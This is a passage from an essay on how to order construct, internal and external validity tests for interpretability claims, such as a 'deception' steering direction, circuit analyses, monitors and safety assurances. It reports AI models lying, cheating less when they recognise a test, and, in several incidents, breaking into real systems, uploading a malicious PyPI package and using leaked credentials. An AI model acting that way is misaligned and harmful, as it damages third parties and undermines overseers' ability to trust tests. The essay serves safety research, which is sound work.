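The claim that all three types of validity are necessary is hard to dispute, partly because of how the view's proponents define validity. Schwitzgebel argued in an earlier essay, *What is validity in social science* (2020), that validity is "nothing but a fancy word for truth". On that definition, a claim with several parts is valid only if every part is true. "The butler poisoned the duke in the library" is false if it was the cook, if the victim was the earl, if it happened in the garden, or if the duke died of a heart attack.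 A detective may still want to start with the toxicology report, because needing every part to be true doesn't settle which part to check first.

If anything, the order of testing matters more when a claim needs all three types of validity, because a team can save money by stopping at the first failure, as with Guala's timetable. Suppose the causal test for *d* costs 1 unit and the claim has a 95% chance of passing. Checking the name costs 4 units, with a 50% chance of passing, and checking other settings costs 20, with a 60% chance. If the results are independent, testing the name, then the cause, then other settings costs 4 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.95 × 20 = 14 units on average. The reverse order costs about 23.

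A team also can't decide what to give up just from knowing that all three types of validity are necessary. Suppose it is 95% confident about the cause (internal validity), 50% about the name (construct validity) and 80% about other settings (external validity). If these are independent, its confidence in the whole claim is 0.95 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 38%. If it can run only one more study, removing all doubt about the cause would raise the total to 40%, while raising confidence in the name to 70% would raise it to about 53%. The second study would be far more valuable, even though all three types are equally necessary. Esterling and colleagues leave open how to handle trade-offs between the types.

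The claim that no validity type is separate from the others is harder to defend. In their own example, the lab knows that *A* caused *B* in *C* without knowing which part of the postcard was responsible. They think this knowledge is worth little by itself, but that doesn't make it inseparable from the rest.

Their definitions even imply a one-way dependence. Weak construct validity requires that α makes a difference to *B*, and their weak form of external validity requires that the effect of *A* on *B* depends on γ. Neither can hold if nothing in the experiment had any effect. Under the 2002 definitions, a label can be accurate even when the treatment does nothing, as when a researcher correctly describes a course of therapy that didn't help. So internal validity has a kind of logical priority under the newer definitions that it lacks under the older ones. This priority is very limited, and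 it doesn't determine which test to run first.

The argument works best against its targets, people who apply a double standard by insisting on deduction for the causal step and then guessing at the label. But a researcher can meet the deductive standard by writing "we assume that *d* carries only deception", after which the conclusion follows. The strength of the case then depends on how plausible the assumption is, which is a matter of degree. A team that is 90% sure of each of three independent parts is 73% sure of the whole, which falls short of deduction but is much better than a guess.

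Esterling and colleagues recommend that researchers state α, β and γ explicitly and defend the assumption that everything else in the bundle is inert. They also recommend writing "a causal effect" instead of "the causal effect" when researchers have established only internal validity. A safety team could follow these recommendations whichever type of validity it studied first.

### Using a cause without naming it

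Esterling and colleagues use the term "historicist's refuge" for the defence that a study was only ever about one place and time. They doubt that social scientists want such limited knowledge, since social scientists choose topics as examples of something more general. This criticism is weaker for neural networks. A result from Riverside is about the past, but adding 8*d* on the same prompts will have the same effect tomorrow if the model's weights haven't changed.

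A steering result can also be useful before anyone knows what the direction represents. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* steered Llama-3.1-70B against deception in scenarios where it had made something up without being told to. A direction derived from instructed deception turned about 97% of the fabrications into answers that a judge model rated honest, compared with 86% for a direction derived from unprompted deception and 35% on average for random directions. The number of scenarios was small, but the gap is large. Someone who only wants this model to fabricate less in scenarios like these could use either direction without deciding whether it represents deception, role-play or something else.

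They would still need to label the effect correctly. If the judge had mistaken vague answers for honest ones, the steering might have made the model evasive rather than honest. In a check on 120 responses, the judge and a human agreed 85% of the time about whether a response contained a fabrication, which is decent but leaves room for error. For this purpose, construct validity matters much more for the outcome than for the cause, a difference that is lost when construct validity is ranked as a single item.

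Finding a cause is less useful for work on another model if we can't reliably say what that cause represents. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce sycophancy using vectors built for a different purpose, to represent roles such as Skeptic and Judge. They measured how strongly the model preferred the answer that matched the user's opinion. On average, the vectors for three critical roles achieved 68% of the reduction from a purpose-built vector on a Gemma model and 98% on a Qwen model, even though they were nearly at right angles to it. Random vectors also reduced sycophancy on Qwen, so part of the effect there may come from disturbing the model in any direction.

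Steering towards two other roles, Scientist and Contrarian, reduced sycophancy on Gemma, but on Qwen it was steering away from them that reduced it. Anyone who tuned the Contrarian vector on Gemma and then used it the same way on Qwen would have steered in the wrong direction. Knowing that the vector worked was enough to use it on Gemma, but predicting its effect on another model required knowing more about why it worked.

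### One experiment, several conclusions

In *Experimental practices and objectivity in the social sciences*, Jiménez-Buedo and Russo (2021) object to rankings of internal and external validity for a different reason, which is that the pair leaves out construct validity. Many researchers and philosophers talk as if every question about an experiment concerned either what happened inside it or whether the result holds outside it. Deciding what the treatment represents is neither kind of question, because it goes beyond the data but doesn't predict what would happen elsewhere.

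Jiménez-Buedo and Russo think that leaving out construct validity encourages people to assume that each experiment supports only one conclusion. Their main example is a World Bank programme in Tamil Nadu, India, that gave mothers food and taught them about nutrition. Children's health improved. A similar programme in Bangladesh failed, and one explanation is that fathers or mothers-in-law often controlled the family's food there. Philosophers usually cite this as a failure of external validity. Jiménez-Buedo and Russo point out that someone who knew about Bangladeshi families could have drawn a different conclusion from the Indian results, that it helps to support whoever controls the food.

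In other cases, even the experimenters leave the conclusion open. In a 2015 study, David Fielding and Stephen Knowles paid people for filling in a survey and then sent them past a charity's collection box. People gave almost nothing unless someone had told them they could donate. The result could be about fundraising, or it could help explain why people are so generous in laboratory games, where handing them money to divide is already a sort of request. Jiménez-Buedo and Russo argue that no one can say what lies "outside" this experiment until someone decides what it was about. They accept that using only internal and external validity does less harm when everybody agrees on the constructs, as in a trial of whether sex education in Washington schools delayed pupils' first sexual experience.

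They conclude that an experiment can settle a causal dispute only if the two sides already share background assumptions, including agreement about the constructs. This is true of a single experiment, but a follow-up experiment can help settle a disagreement about constructs. Suppose two researchers disagree about whether the Indian programme worked by reaching mothers or by reaching whoever controls the food. They can test this by supporting fathers in families where fathers control the food. They have to agree on what each view predicts, but not on which view is correct.

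The nutrition case also provides a better reason than joint necessity for refusing to rank construct against external validity. Compare two claims:

- Supporting mothers improves children's nutrition where mothers control the food.
- Supporting whoever controls the food improves children's nutrition.

Both versions of the claim fit the results from India and Bangladesh. The first puts control of the food in γ, and the second puts it in α. Overlooking that control is an external error in the first version and a construct error in the second, so ranking one type above the other would lead to different advice about the same mistake. Rewording the claim in this way doesn't fix an internal error. If the Indian children would have got healthier without the programme, its results support neither version.

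The team with *d* could face the same choice of wording if steering produces lies only when the model has a character to play. It could say that *d* causes lying in role-play, or that *d* strengthens the character and a stronger character lies more. Either way, the team should run the same prompts with and without a character before it trusts the monitor.

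## A published fixed order for circuit claims

Interpretability has at least one detailed ranking of its own. Mechanistic Validity, a framework for evaluating claims about circuits, puts five types of validity in order: construct, measurement, internal, external and interpretive. It covers claims of the form "component C implements computation T in model M" and sorts existing tests, such as ablation and patching, by the type of validity they support.

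The framework is a website with pages dated May 2026, and its main pages name no author or institution. Some of its examples refer to "this project", and many concern how GPT-2 Small makes verbs agree with their subjects, so it may have grown out of one group's work on that problem. We should treat it as one proposal, not a standard of the field. The order also varies within the site, as Mechanistic Validity's *Reading This Site* moves measurement from second place to fourth.

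### The two added types

Measurement validity concerns the tool that produced a score. Mechanistic Validity's *Measurement Validity* compares it to checking a laboratory assay before using the assay to judge a drug. The score should change little when researchers draw new prompts, and it should be well above the score for a random baseline. Most of this fits the 2002 scheme, where noisy scores threaten statistical conclusion validity and scores that measure the wrong thing threaten construct validity. Grouping the checks is still useful because many take little effort and researchers often skip them.

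Reliability is an example. Mechanistic Validity's *Measurement Theory* defines it as

reliability = variance of true scores / (variance of true scores + variance of errors)

and treats 0.7 as acceptable. If a score has a reliability of 0.6 on 50 prompts, doubling the number of prompts should raise it to (2 × 0.6)/(1 + 0.6) = 0.75.

Interpretive validity concerns how researchers describe a result. Mechanistic Validity's *Interpretive Validity* uses three levels of description that come from David Marr's work on vision. Applied to direction *d*, they might look like this:

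| Level | Example of a claim | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| Implementational | The model needs *d* in order to lie | Ablation, plus a matching structure in the weights |
| Algorithmic | The model uses *d* to store whether the user would believe a lie | Swaps that change the answer as a stated algorithm predicts |
| Computational | The purpose of *d* is to hide the truth from users | Behaviour across different kinds of prompts and models |

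The framework ends with a separate check of whether the conclusion fits its evidence. A claim fails if it is made at a higher level than the evidence supports, or if the researchers never tested an alternative explanation. In the 2002 account, this check is already part of every type of validity, because validity is a property of inferences.

### Gates and verdicts

Mechanistic Validity's *Dependency Order* gives a reason for each gate and some advice to go with it.

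| Gate | Stated reason | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Construct before everything else | A claim has no definite content until some result would count against it | Define the construct before choosing tools |
| Measurement before internal | Every causal result rests on a number from some tool | Check reliability and baselines before interpreting the result |
| Internal before external | Only an established local result can generalise | Test other tasks and models once the local case is strong |
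| Interpretive last | It audits the finished verdict | Start with the weakest description and upgrade it only if the evidence allows |

Mechanistic Validity's *The Five Validity Types* adds the qualification that researchers don't have to finish work on one type before starting on the next. The order applies to verdicts, which must name the types that still lack evidence and can't use strong evidence of one type to make up for a lack of another. This is hard to reconcile with the advice to delay tests on other models, which is plainly about timing. If we accept this qualification, researchers can run the tests in any sequence, and the order restricts only what they may conclude.

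Mechanistic Validity's *Verdicts* defines five tiers:

| Tier | Main requirements |
|---|---|
| Proposed | A defined claim, a prediction that could fail, and at least one measurement |
| Causally suggestive | Removing the component changes the behaviour more than removing random components does |
| Mechanistically supported | The component is also sufficient, matters much more for this behaviour than for others, and gives repeatable results |
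| Triangulated | Methods with different assumptions agree, and the result holds for new kinds of prompts or another model size |
| Validated | All five types pass, every part has a known function, and a new quantitative prediction has come true |

There are two further verdicts, "underdetermined" for evidence that fits several explanations equally well and "disconfirmed" for evidence against the claim.

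The pages also differ on the tiers. *The Five Validity Types* puts Triangulated below Mechanistically supported and says no published interpretability paper has reached Validated, the top tier. Mechanistic Validity's *Case Studies* rates two results as Validated, both about toy models. In one, researchers explained every weight matrix of a small network trained to do modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces.

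### Twenty-six heads in GPT-2 Small

In 2022, Wang and colleagues identified 26 attention heads in GPT-2 Small that complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. On their account, some heads detect that "John" appears twice, others reduce attention to "John", and the name mover heads copy the remaining name to the output.

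They measured performance by how much higher the model scored the right name than the wrong one. The whole model's margin was 3.56. When they set everything outside the 26 heads to its average value, the margin was 3.10, or 87% of the original. Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* judges the circuit as follows:

| Type | Verdict | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construct | Partial | The name movers' weights are suited to copying names | No comparison with related tasks |
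| Measurement | Partial | A comparison with random components | No confidence interval for the 87% |
| Internal | Causally suggestive | Evidence of necessity and sufficiency | Results depend on the ablation method |
| External | Weak | A large effect on the task | Templated prompts and a single model |
| Interpretive | Strong | The three steps match the order of the layers | Other circuits might do the same job |

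The overall verdict is "causally suggestive", approaching the tier above.

According to the case study, the 2024 re-examination of circuit scores found that the 87% score fell below 50% under other ablation methods. Under the framework, this is a weakness in internal validity, but by the 2002 definitions it is also a failure of external validity, because the result doesn't hold for other ways of intervening. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* tested circuits for the same task and simplified versions of an image classifier. It certified some high scores, but found that the scores were sensitive to the choice of interventions and that some apparent differences between methods had no statistical support.

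The circuit kept working when Wang and colleagues changed the names or their order. That is fairly weak evidence about ordinary text and no evidence about larger models. The case study also credits Méloux and colleagues with finding other circuits for this task that do about as well, but their exhaustive search, described earlier, covered only small logic networks and part of a digit classifier. It makes such alternatives in GPT-2 plausible but doesn't show that they exist.

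A comparison with other tasks would show whether the heads are specific to indirect objects. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) made a similar comparison for subject-verb agreement circuits in five models. The agreement circuits scored 0 on a different task, while that task's own circuits scored between 0.911 and 0.964 in four of the models and 0.511 in the smallest. The agreement circuits were apparently quite specific, but they weren't entirely stable. Repeating the search gave a different set of connections in every model, even in the one where both searches kept exactly 153 connections.

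The case study wrongly lists 87% as the performance lost when researchers remove the circuit. That figure is the performance that remains when they remove everything else, and the two can be very different if other components compensate. The case study also marks the three-step story as passing because it has evidence at the algorithmic level, but later says that the paper's algorithmic claims have no valid evidence.

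The overall verdict has a more serious problem. *Measurement Theory* requires a confidence interval for any verdict above Proposed, and the case study found none for the 87%. The framework's best-studied circuit should therefore be in the bottom tier, alongside probes that nobody has tested causally. The evidence still seems to me to support the more generous verdict. *Measurement Theory* gives a hypothetical interval from 75% to 99%, and even the bottom of that range would be a large effect.

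### What a measurement gate catches

The framework's best example uses an alignment score like the one Sutter and colleagues used, which measures how often swaps change a model's answer as a candidate algorithm predicts. Suppose one layer of GPT-2 Small scores 0.48 for subject-verb agreement, within the published range of 0.40 to 0.60 for one family of methods. If the same procedure scores 0.44 with random vectors, most of the score reflects what the procedure can do with almost any input. The difference is only 0.04, and Mechanistic Validity requires more than 0.10.

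More data wouldn't fix this. With 200 swaps in each condition, the standard error of the difference is about 0.05, so the gap could easily be chance. With 10,000 swaps it is about 0.007, and the gap is almost certainly real, but it is still only four percentage points. A team that reported "0.48, with a very narrow confidence interval" would have a reliable number but very little evidence that the layer stores what it should store under the algorithm.

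The figures are illustrative and vary across the site. *Measurement Theory* supposes a random baseline of 0.38, which makes the gap exactly 0.10, still not enough. Mechanistic Validity's *How to Write a Verdict Statement* rates the same 0.48 "Causally suggestive (pending baselines)", so the result passes the gate before anyone has checked the baselines.

Baselines also differ widely between measures. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, random circuits with the same number of connections scored between 0 and 0.004, so 0.48 would have been impressive there. This is a good reason to report a baseline with every score. But a team has to run the swaps again with random vectors to get the baseline, so the evidence for measurement validity comes from the same kind of experiment as the evidence for internal validity.

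### Which gates are logical?

The reason for establishing construct validity first is partly logical, because nobody can test whether a head "moves names" without some idea of what would count against the claim. That supports starting with a provisional definition. But the framework's version of construct validity also includes task specificity, which a team can test only by removing the circuit and testing the model on other tasks. The framework lists the same experiment under internal validity as "specificity" and under external validity as "selectivity", and the case study marks all three as untested. Since the experiment belongs to all three types of validity, the team can't decide when to run it by ranking the types.

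The measurement gate concerns what researchers can know. Whether the 26 heads perform the task doesn't depend on how well anyone measures them, but a team with an untrustworthy score can't tell whether they do. Some of the requirements are only reporting rules. For example, the framework requires researchers to compare each score with a published one, which is impossible in the first study of a new task.

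Internal validity has to come before external validity only if the claim is that a local result carries over. As with the objections to Guala, a team could find name movers in a larger model whether or not GPT-2 Small has any. A positive result in another architecture could be good evidence about that architecture even if the local case is missing, though the framework calls such a result "noise". Bugaud's *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks* proposes a pipeline in which researchers register a prediction, test it on models they haven't used before, and only then intervene.

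The last gate is nearly a tautology, since nobody can compare a conclusion with evidence that doesn't exist yet. But part of interpretive validity belongs at the beginning, because researchers need to decide which level of claim they are making to know what evidence to collect. Mechanistic Validity's *How to Audit a Claim* makes that decision the first of five steps.

### Does the weakest link make the order redundant?

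Mechanistic Validity sets the overall verdict with a weakest-link rule. Each type of validity puts a ceiling on the tier, and the lowest ceiling wins:

tier = min(construct, measurement, internal, external, interpretive)

The verdict is the lowest of the ceilings set by the five types, so it depends on how low each ceiling is and not on the order of the types. Unreliable measurement limits an otherwise excellent claim to Proposed. An otherwise excellent claim that nobody has tested on new prompts or models can reach Mechanistically supported, two tiers higher.

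The framework ranks failures by how much damage they do, but this ranking does not require that any type depend on another. The ceilings also supply the common scale that a weakest-link rule needs, but that scale is stipulated, because somebody had to decide that an unreliable score is worse than an untested generalisation.

The rule implies an order of work that depends on the claim. If the internal ceiling is tier 2 and the external ceiling is tier 3, more external evidence can't improve the verdict until the internal evidence improves. If the ceilings are reversed, the team should start with external validity.

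### Checklists without an order

The evaluation protocol that Barez and colleagues recommend has five dimensions and ranks none of them:

- **Attribution faithfulness:** whether the importance a method assigns to a component matches the effect of intervening on it.
- **Completeness:** how much of the behaviour or the activations the explanation covers.
- **Stability:** whether the finding survives new random seeds, small changes of settings and paraphrased inputs.
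- **Causal validity:** whether the component is necessary, sufficient and specific.
- **Human interpretability:** whether the explanation helps people predict or repair the model.

Under the protocol, researchers first define the behaviour and what counts as success, then choose baselines, apply their method, evaluate it on all five dimensions and report everything, including failures. The first two steps cover much of what the construct and measurement gates require. After that, the emphasis depends on the method. For steering vectors, Barez and colleagues stress side effects and stability across strengths, while for probes they stress searching for confounding factors.

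Their test of human interpretability is also stricter than a check on wording. Researchers could explain the three-step account of the 26 heads to one group of people, then ask that group and a second group without the explanation to predict GPT-2's answers to new sentences. If the first group is right 80% of the time and the second 65%, the explanation improves accuracy by 15 percentage points. An explanation that matches its evidence perfectly could still produce no improvement.

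*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) offers a shorter list of criteria for claims to have found a minimal circuit. Its auditing tool checked a toy explanation of the indirect-object task. The explanation met most of the criteria but failed because nobody had tried several starting points or explored what happened when two components were equally good candidates for removal. Either gap could mean that the circuit was one of several equally plausible ones, and the tool could report this without deciding whether the problem was one of construct or internal validity.

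An unordered list of tests doesn't settle how to interpret mixed results. If a circuit does well on causal validity and badly on stability, the protocol from Barez and colleagues requires researchers to report both, but gives no rule for what to conclude. They acknowledge that their thresholds may be arbitrary and that testing all five dimensions could take too many resources in large studies. A team that can't run every test has to choose which ones to drop.

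In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) count an explanation as valid only if it makes predictions that could fail and traces a causal chain through the model. To choose between explanations that meet both requirements, they give most weight to simplicity, success on new data, and how hard the explanation is to adjust after the fact, but they don't rank these three criteria.

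## Which order best protects a safety conclusion

A team that can't run every test should first consider how it plans to use the claim. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) lists several goals for research on model internals, including monitoring models for signs of dangerous cognition, modifying their mechanisms, and predicting what they will do in new situations. Direction *d* could serve any of these purposes, and could also help explain why a model has already done something harmful.

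Each use relies on a different claim and is most exposed to a different failure:

| Use of *d* | Claim the team relies on | Most harmful failure | Costlier error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor in deployment | *d* is high when the model lies to real users | External | A missed lie, unless false alarms are very numerous |
| Edit that removes a behaviour | Without *d*, the model can't lie | Internal | False reassurance |
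| Assurance that a trait is absent | *d* stays low, so the model isn't deceptive | Construct | False reassurance, by a wide margin |
| Explanation of an incident | *d* made the model lie on this occasion | Internal | False reassurance, in most cases |

These are judgements, and some are closer than others.

### A monitor in deployment

A monitor has to work on real conversations, so an external failure does the most harm, whether the monitor misses what it should catch or flags harmless text. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) tests detectors for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read. One detector missed many attacks in computer code but raised few false alarms there. Another caught attacks in code but flagged many harmless legal documents. A single overall score hid both problems. These detectors read text rather than activations, but a team that reports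 only one accuracy figure for *d* could hide similar problems.

One missed lie usually does more harm than one false alarm, but there may be far more false alarms. Suppose a model lies in 100 of a million conversations, and the monitor catches 90% of the lies and flags 1% of the honest conversations. The monitor misses 10 lies and raises 9,999 false alarms. The missed lies do more harm in total only if each one is more than about 1,000 times as harmful as having to check a false alarm. That is plausible for a lie that conceals sabotage, but not for a lie about having read a document.

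Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a choice of this kind. Because the model had become better at hacking, Anthropic set a wider safety margin for its misuse classifiers and accepted that they would keep blocking some harmless requests.

The balance can shift after deployment. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) examines probes whose alarm threshold stays fixed while the developer updates the model. Harmless updates changed the false-alarm rate, although the AUC hardly moved. This could happen if an update added the same amount to every reading. The monitor would rank lies and honest answers as before, but more honest answers would cross the threshold.

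Estimating the false-alarm rate on a trusted set of harmless prompts caught most of the damaging updates, while checking the ranking missed most. The estimate takes little work because nobody has to collect or label any lies, but without labeled lies it can't measure how many the monitor has started to miss.

A monitor rarely has to be the only safeguard, so any one failure is less serious. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* found that probes effectively complemented classifiers that don't use the model's internals. But both performed worse when the inputs changed, so they may fail together.

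### An edit that removes a behaviour

Suppose the team deletes *d* from every activation so that the model can no longer use it to lie. The team can easily check whether this reduces lying on its test prompts. The greater danger is that *d* was only one of several mechanisms for lying, and that another takes over on prompts the team didn't try.

The team's underlying mistake was about cause, because it wrongly thought that the model's lies depended on *d*. Under the 2002 definitions, we could also call the return of lying an external failure, since the edit worked in one setting and not in another. Trying more prompts might eventually reveal the mistake, but a direct search for backup components is more likely to show the team what to fix.

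False reassurance is harmful here because the edit also disables a warning. Once the edit removes *d*, the reading *h*·*d* is always zero, so a monitor based on *d* will never raise an alarm again, even if the model still lies.

If the team wrongly concludes that a successful edit failed, it will probably just do more testing. A construct failure would also be fairly easy to notice. If *d* mostly carries role-play, for example, the edited model might become bad at writing fiction, and users would complain.

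### An assurance that a trait is absent

A safety assurance depends on a detector not firing, but a detector that measures the wrong thing will often not fire even when the model is unsafe. In *The Secret Agenda*, most of the features labelled as related to deception did not activate while models lied.

Suppose a team starts with a 10% probability that a model is prone to strategic deception. If *d* has the right name, it rises during the team's tests in 90% of cases where the trait is present, and never where the trait is absent. The team runs the tests and *d* stays low. If the team is certain that the name is right, the probability of deception falls to about 1.1%. If there is instead a 40% chance that *d* represents something unrelated and would have stayed low anyway, the probability falls only to 4.9%.

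Better evidence on whether *d* measures deception would help more than another thousand prompts. For instance, the team could train a model to deceive and check whether *d* rises in that model. Even if it does, deception might look different inside a model that nobody trained to deceive.

External validity is a close second for assurances, because models may recognise tests. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task that invited cheating and added one line telling the model that the environment was part of a benchmark. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while Claude Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The result comes from a couple of days' work on a single environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. But if a model behaves better when it recognises a test, low readings of *d* during tests may be weak evidence about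 deployment.

False reassurance does much more harm than a false alarm because developers use assurances to decide whether to release a model and which other safeguards it needs. A false alarm delays the release, and further testing can correct it, but it may be impossible to undo what a released model has done. Developers do revise their assurances. In its September 2026 system card, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after a series of security incidents.

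### An explanation of an incident

Anthropic also published an assessment of four of those incidents, in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.

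Internal validity matters most when the team needs to know what made the model act as it did in one past event. An explanation of that event can be true even if nothing like it happens again.

Anthropic's first explanation was too reassuring. In July 2026, it described the incidents as closer to operational failures because the models repeatedly wrote in their reasoning that the internet was a simulation. It later decided that Claude's statements alone didn't justify such strong claims about what Claude believed. It now attributes the behaviour to recklessness and biased reasoning. This changes the remedy from mainly improving network settings to changing training. If Anthropic had wrongly blamed the model, it would have wasted some effort on retraining, which seems less harmful than leaving a reckless model as it was.

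Part of the revised assessment rests on model internals. Anthropic used two tools to look for doubts that Mythos 5 hadn't stated. A natural language autoencoder describes activations in ordinary prose. The template lens, or T-lens, measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a given word. Of 234 actions where the model explicitly called its environment simulated, the autoencoder's descriptions for 44 (19%) indicated that the environment was real. On the T-lens, words of uncertainty such as "perhaps" appeared at 11.6% of token positions in sentences that framed the environment as simulated, compared with 8.2% in a matched control.

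This evidence partly addresses construct validity. The two tools work differently, but their results agreed, and Anthropic checked that the nearby text contained no expressions of doubt that might explain the autoencoder's descriptions. But these autoencoders sometimes produce false descriptions. To interpret the 19%, we would want to know how often the same signal appears when a model really is in a simulation. Anthropic calls the results inconclusive on their own and only weakly suggestive.

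The readings don't cover internal validity. Anthropic's causal evidence came from editing the transcript and running the model again. When Mythos 5 was about to commit to the upload, adding signs that the internet was real raised the share of runs in which it noted that it might be from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the test environment stayed at about 45%. Only an unambiguous statement that the target was a live host on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to do so in 22% of runs.

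These experiments are good evidence that the model's stated belief that it was in a simulation wasn't the only reason it continued. They don't show that the doubts the tools detected had any effect, because Anthropic changed the text and not the activations. To test that, researchers could strengthen or suppress the "this is real" signal and see whether the model stops.

The evidence for external validity is mixed. Claude Opus 4.7, which attacked a real company in another of the incidents, recognised that the company was real but assumed that it was part of the exercise. So the explanation for one incident doesn't fit them all. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) studied a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute by recreating it in simulation. Mythos 5 often attacked people even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that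 an attack would harm real people. The paper also found similar results in models from other developers. This broadens the evidence about behaviour but not about internals.

In June 2026, Anthropic had concluded from interpretability analyses that Mythos 5 was aware that its reckless actions were transgressive while it took them. That finding concerned other actions, but it was less reassuring than the July explanation.

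### An assurance that depends on test awareness

Anthropic used Claude Mythos 5.2's internals to judge how far to trust its own safety tests of the model. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10 for test awareness. A score of 6 or more means the internal readings connect the awareness to something the model chose to do. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1.

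Construct validity has some support from the explicit definition, which requires the model to treat the situation internally as a test and let that shape a substantive choice. But "shape" implies causation, and a judge who connects a reading to a choice hasn't shown that one caused the other. cheema's main objection is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of awareness's effect on the model's behaviour. Internal validity is therefore the biggest gap. Evidence on external validity is also limited, since the 43% describes audits, not ordinary use.

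The gap affects how much assurance the audit can give. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of audit runs, and never when it is aware of the test. If the 43% of runs in which it was aware would otherwise have gone like the rest, the real rate is 2%/0.57, or about 3.5%. If the model would have misbehaved in all of them, the real rate is 45%. We can't tell from the percentage of aware transcripts which figure is closer.

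An intervention could, such as the one that Nanda and colleagues described, in which Anthropic suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal representations of test awareness.

### An illustrative model of testing order

Teams don't know exactly how likely each part of a claim is to fail, but invented figures can show when the order of testing matters. This model assumes that the tests are independent and that a claim passes each test if and only if the part it tests is right. The team drops the claim at the first failure.

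| Test | Probability of failure | Cost | Cost divided by probability of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construct | 0.4 | 2 | 5 |
| Internal | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
| External | 0.5 | 10 | 20 |

The internal test takes little work and most claims pass it, as with steering experiments in the narrow sense. The external test takes a lot of work because the team has to collect and label lies from deployment.

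The rule for two tests, lowest ratio first, also works for three, because swapping two neighbouring tests doesn't change the cost of anything before or after them. Here it gives construct, internal, external. The expected cost is

2 + 0.6 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.9 × 10 = 8.0

If the team already has labelled data from deployment, the effort needed for the external test falls from 10 to 1. This lowers the test's ratio from 20 to 2, so it should go first.

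| Order | Expected cost if the external test costs 10 | Expected cost if it costs 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Construct, internal, external | 8.0 | 3.14 |
| Internal, construct, external | 8.2 | 3.34 |
| Construct, external, internal | 8.3 | 2.9 |
| Internal, external, construct | 10.9 | 2.8 |
| External, construct, internal | 11.3 | 2.3 |
| External, internal, construct | 11.4 | 2.4 |

On these figures, whether construct or internal validity comes first makes a difference of only 0.2 units. The position of the external test matters much more. It should go first if it takes less than 2.5 units, between the other two if it takes 2.5 to 5, and last if it takes more.

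The order of testing protects a safety conclusion only when the team might stop early and rely on the claim anyway, perhaps because a release date arrives. If the tests for construct, internal and external validity are decisive and the team runs all three before relying on a claim, it will accept the same claims in any order.

| Tests passed so far | Cost | Probability that the claim is false |
|---|---|---|
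| None | 0 | 0.73 |
| Internal | 1 | 0.70 |
| Construct | 2 | 0.55 |
| Construct and internal | 3 | 0.50 |
| External | 10 | 0.46 |
| External and internal | 11 | 0.40 |
| External and construct | 12 | 0.10 |

A team that runs only the construct and internal tests has a 0.50 chance of relying on a false claim that passes both. Running only the external test lowers that chance to 0.46 but uses more than three times as many units. A team with 12 units available should skip the internal test, because the construct and external tests together reduce the chance of error to 0.10. The internal test alone does very little to reduce it, since most claims would pass anyway.

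### Dependent failures

A direction that fails one validity test is often more likely to fail another. For example, a direction labeled "deception" that actually tracks the instruction to deceive will probably also miss unprompted lies. Suppose mislabeled directions fail the external test 90% of the time. For the overall failure rate to stay at 50%, correctly labeled directions must fail about 23% of the time.

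Each result now gives some information about the other. The chance that a claim is false is 0.23 instead of 0.50 after it passes the construct and internal tests, and 0.17 instead of 0.46 after it passes only the external test.

Dependence can also change the best order. When the external test costs 1, it still goes first, but a direction that passes it then has only an 8% chance of being misnamed. This raises the ratio for the construct test from 5 to 2/0.08 = 25, so the internal test, with a ratio of 10, should come second. The change lowers the expected cost only slightly, from 2.46 to 2.40. In general, a team should choose its next test based on the results so far rather than follow an order set at the start.

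### Imperfect tests

No real test of a deception direction is decisive. Suppose the construct test catches only half of all misnamed directions but never rejects a correctly named one. It then eliminates 20% of claims instead of 40%, so its ratio doubles to 10, the same as the internal test's. The team can run either test first and expect to use the same resources.

However, a quarter of the directions that pass the construct test are now misnamed. If the failures are independent, the other two tests don't reduce that figure, so a team that finishes all three, in any order, still has a 25% chance of being wrong. A second construct test that catches half of the remaining misnamed directions would reduce the chance to about 14%. It would have to be a different kind of test, because repeating the original would probably miss the same directions.

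Tests of external validity can have flaws that are hard to measure. When Anthropic recreated parts of the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated. Anthropic is therefore cautious about how far the results apply to the real world. A model that can recognise a simulated deployment might pass an external test but still act harmfully in a real deployment.

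A test can also reject good claims. If the claim supports a monitor, the team gives up a useful detector, which may be a serious loss if they have nothing better. If it supports an assurance, the team usually has to do more testing before release, which is easier to accept.

### Unequal harms

The 0.50 and 0.46 in the early-stopping table are nearly equal, but they were calculated by treating every false claim as equally bad. Suppose that relying on a claim does 100 units of harm if its most dangerous part is wrong and 10 units for each other part that is wrong. For a monitor, the most dangerous part is the external one. A team that stops after the construct and internal tests faces an expected harm of 0.5 × 100 = 50, while one that stops after the external test alone faces 0.4 × 10 + 0.1 × 10 = 5.

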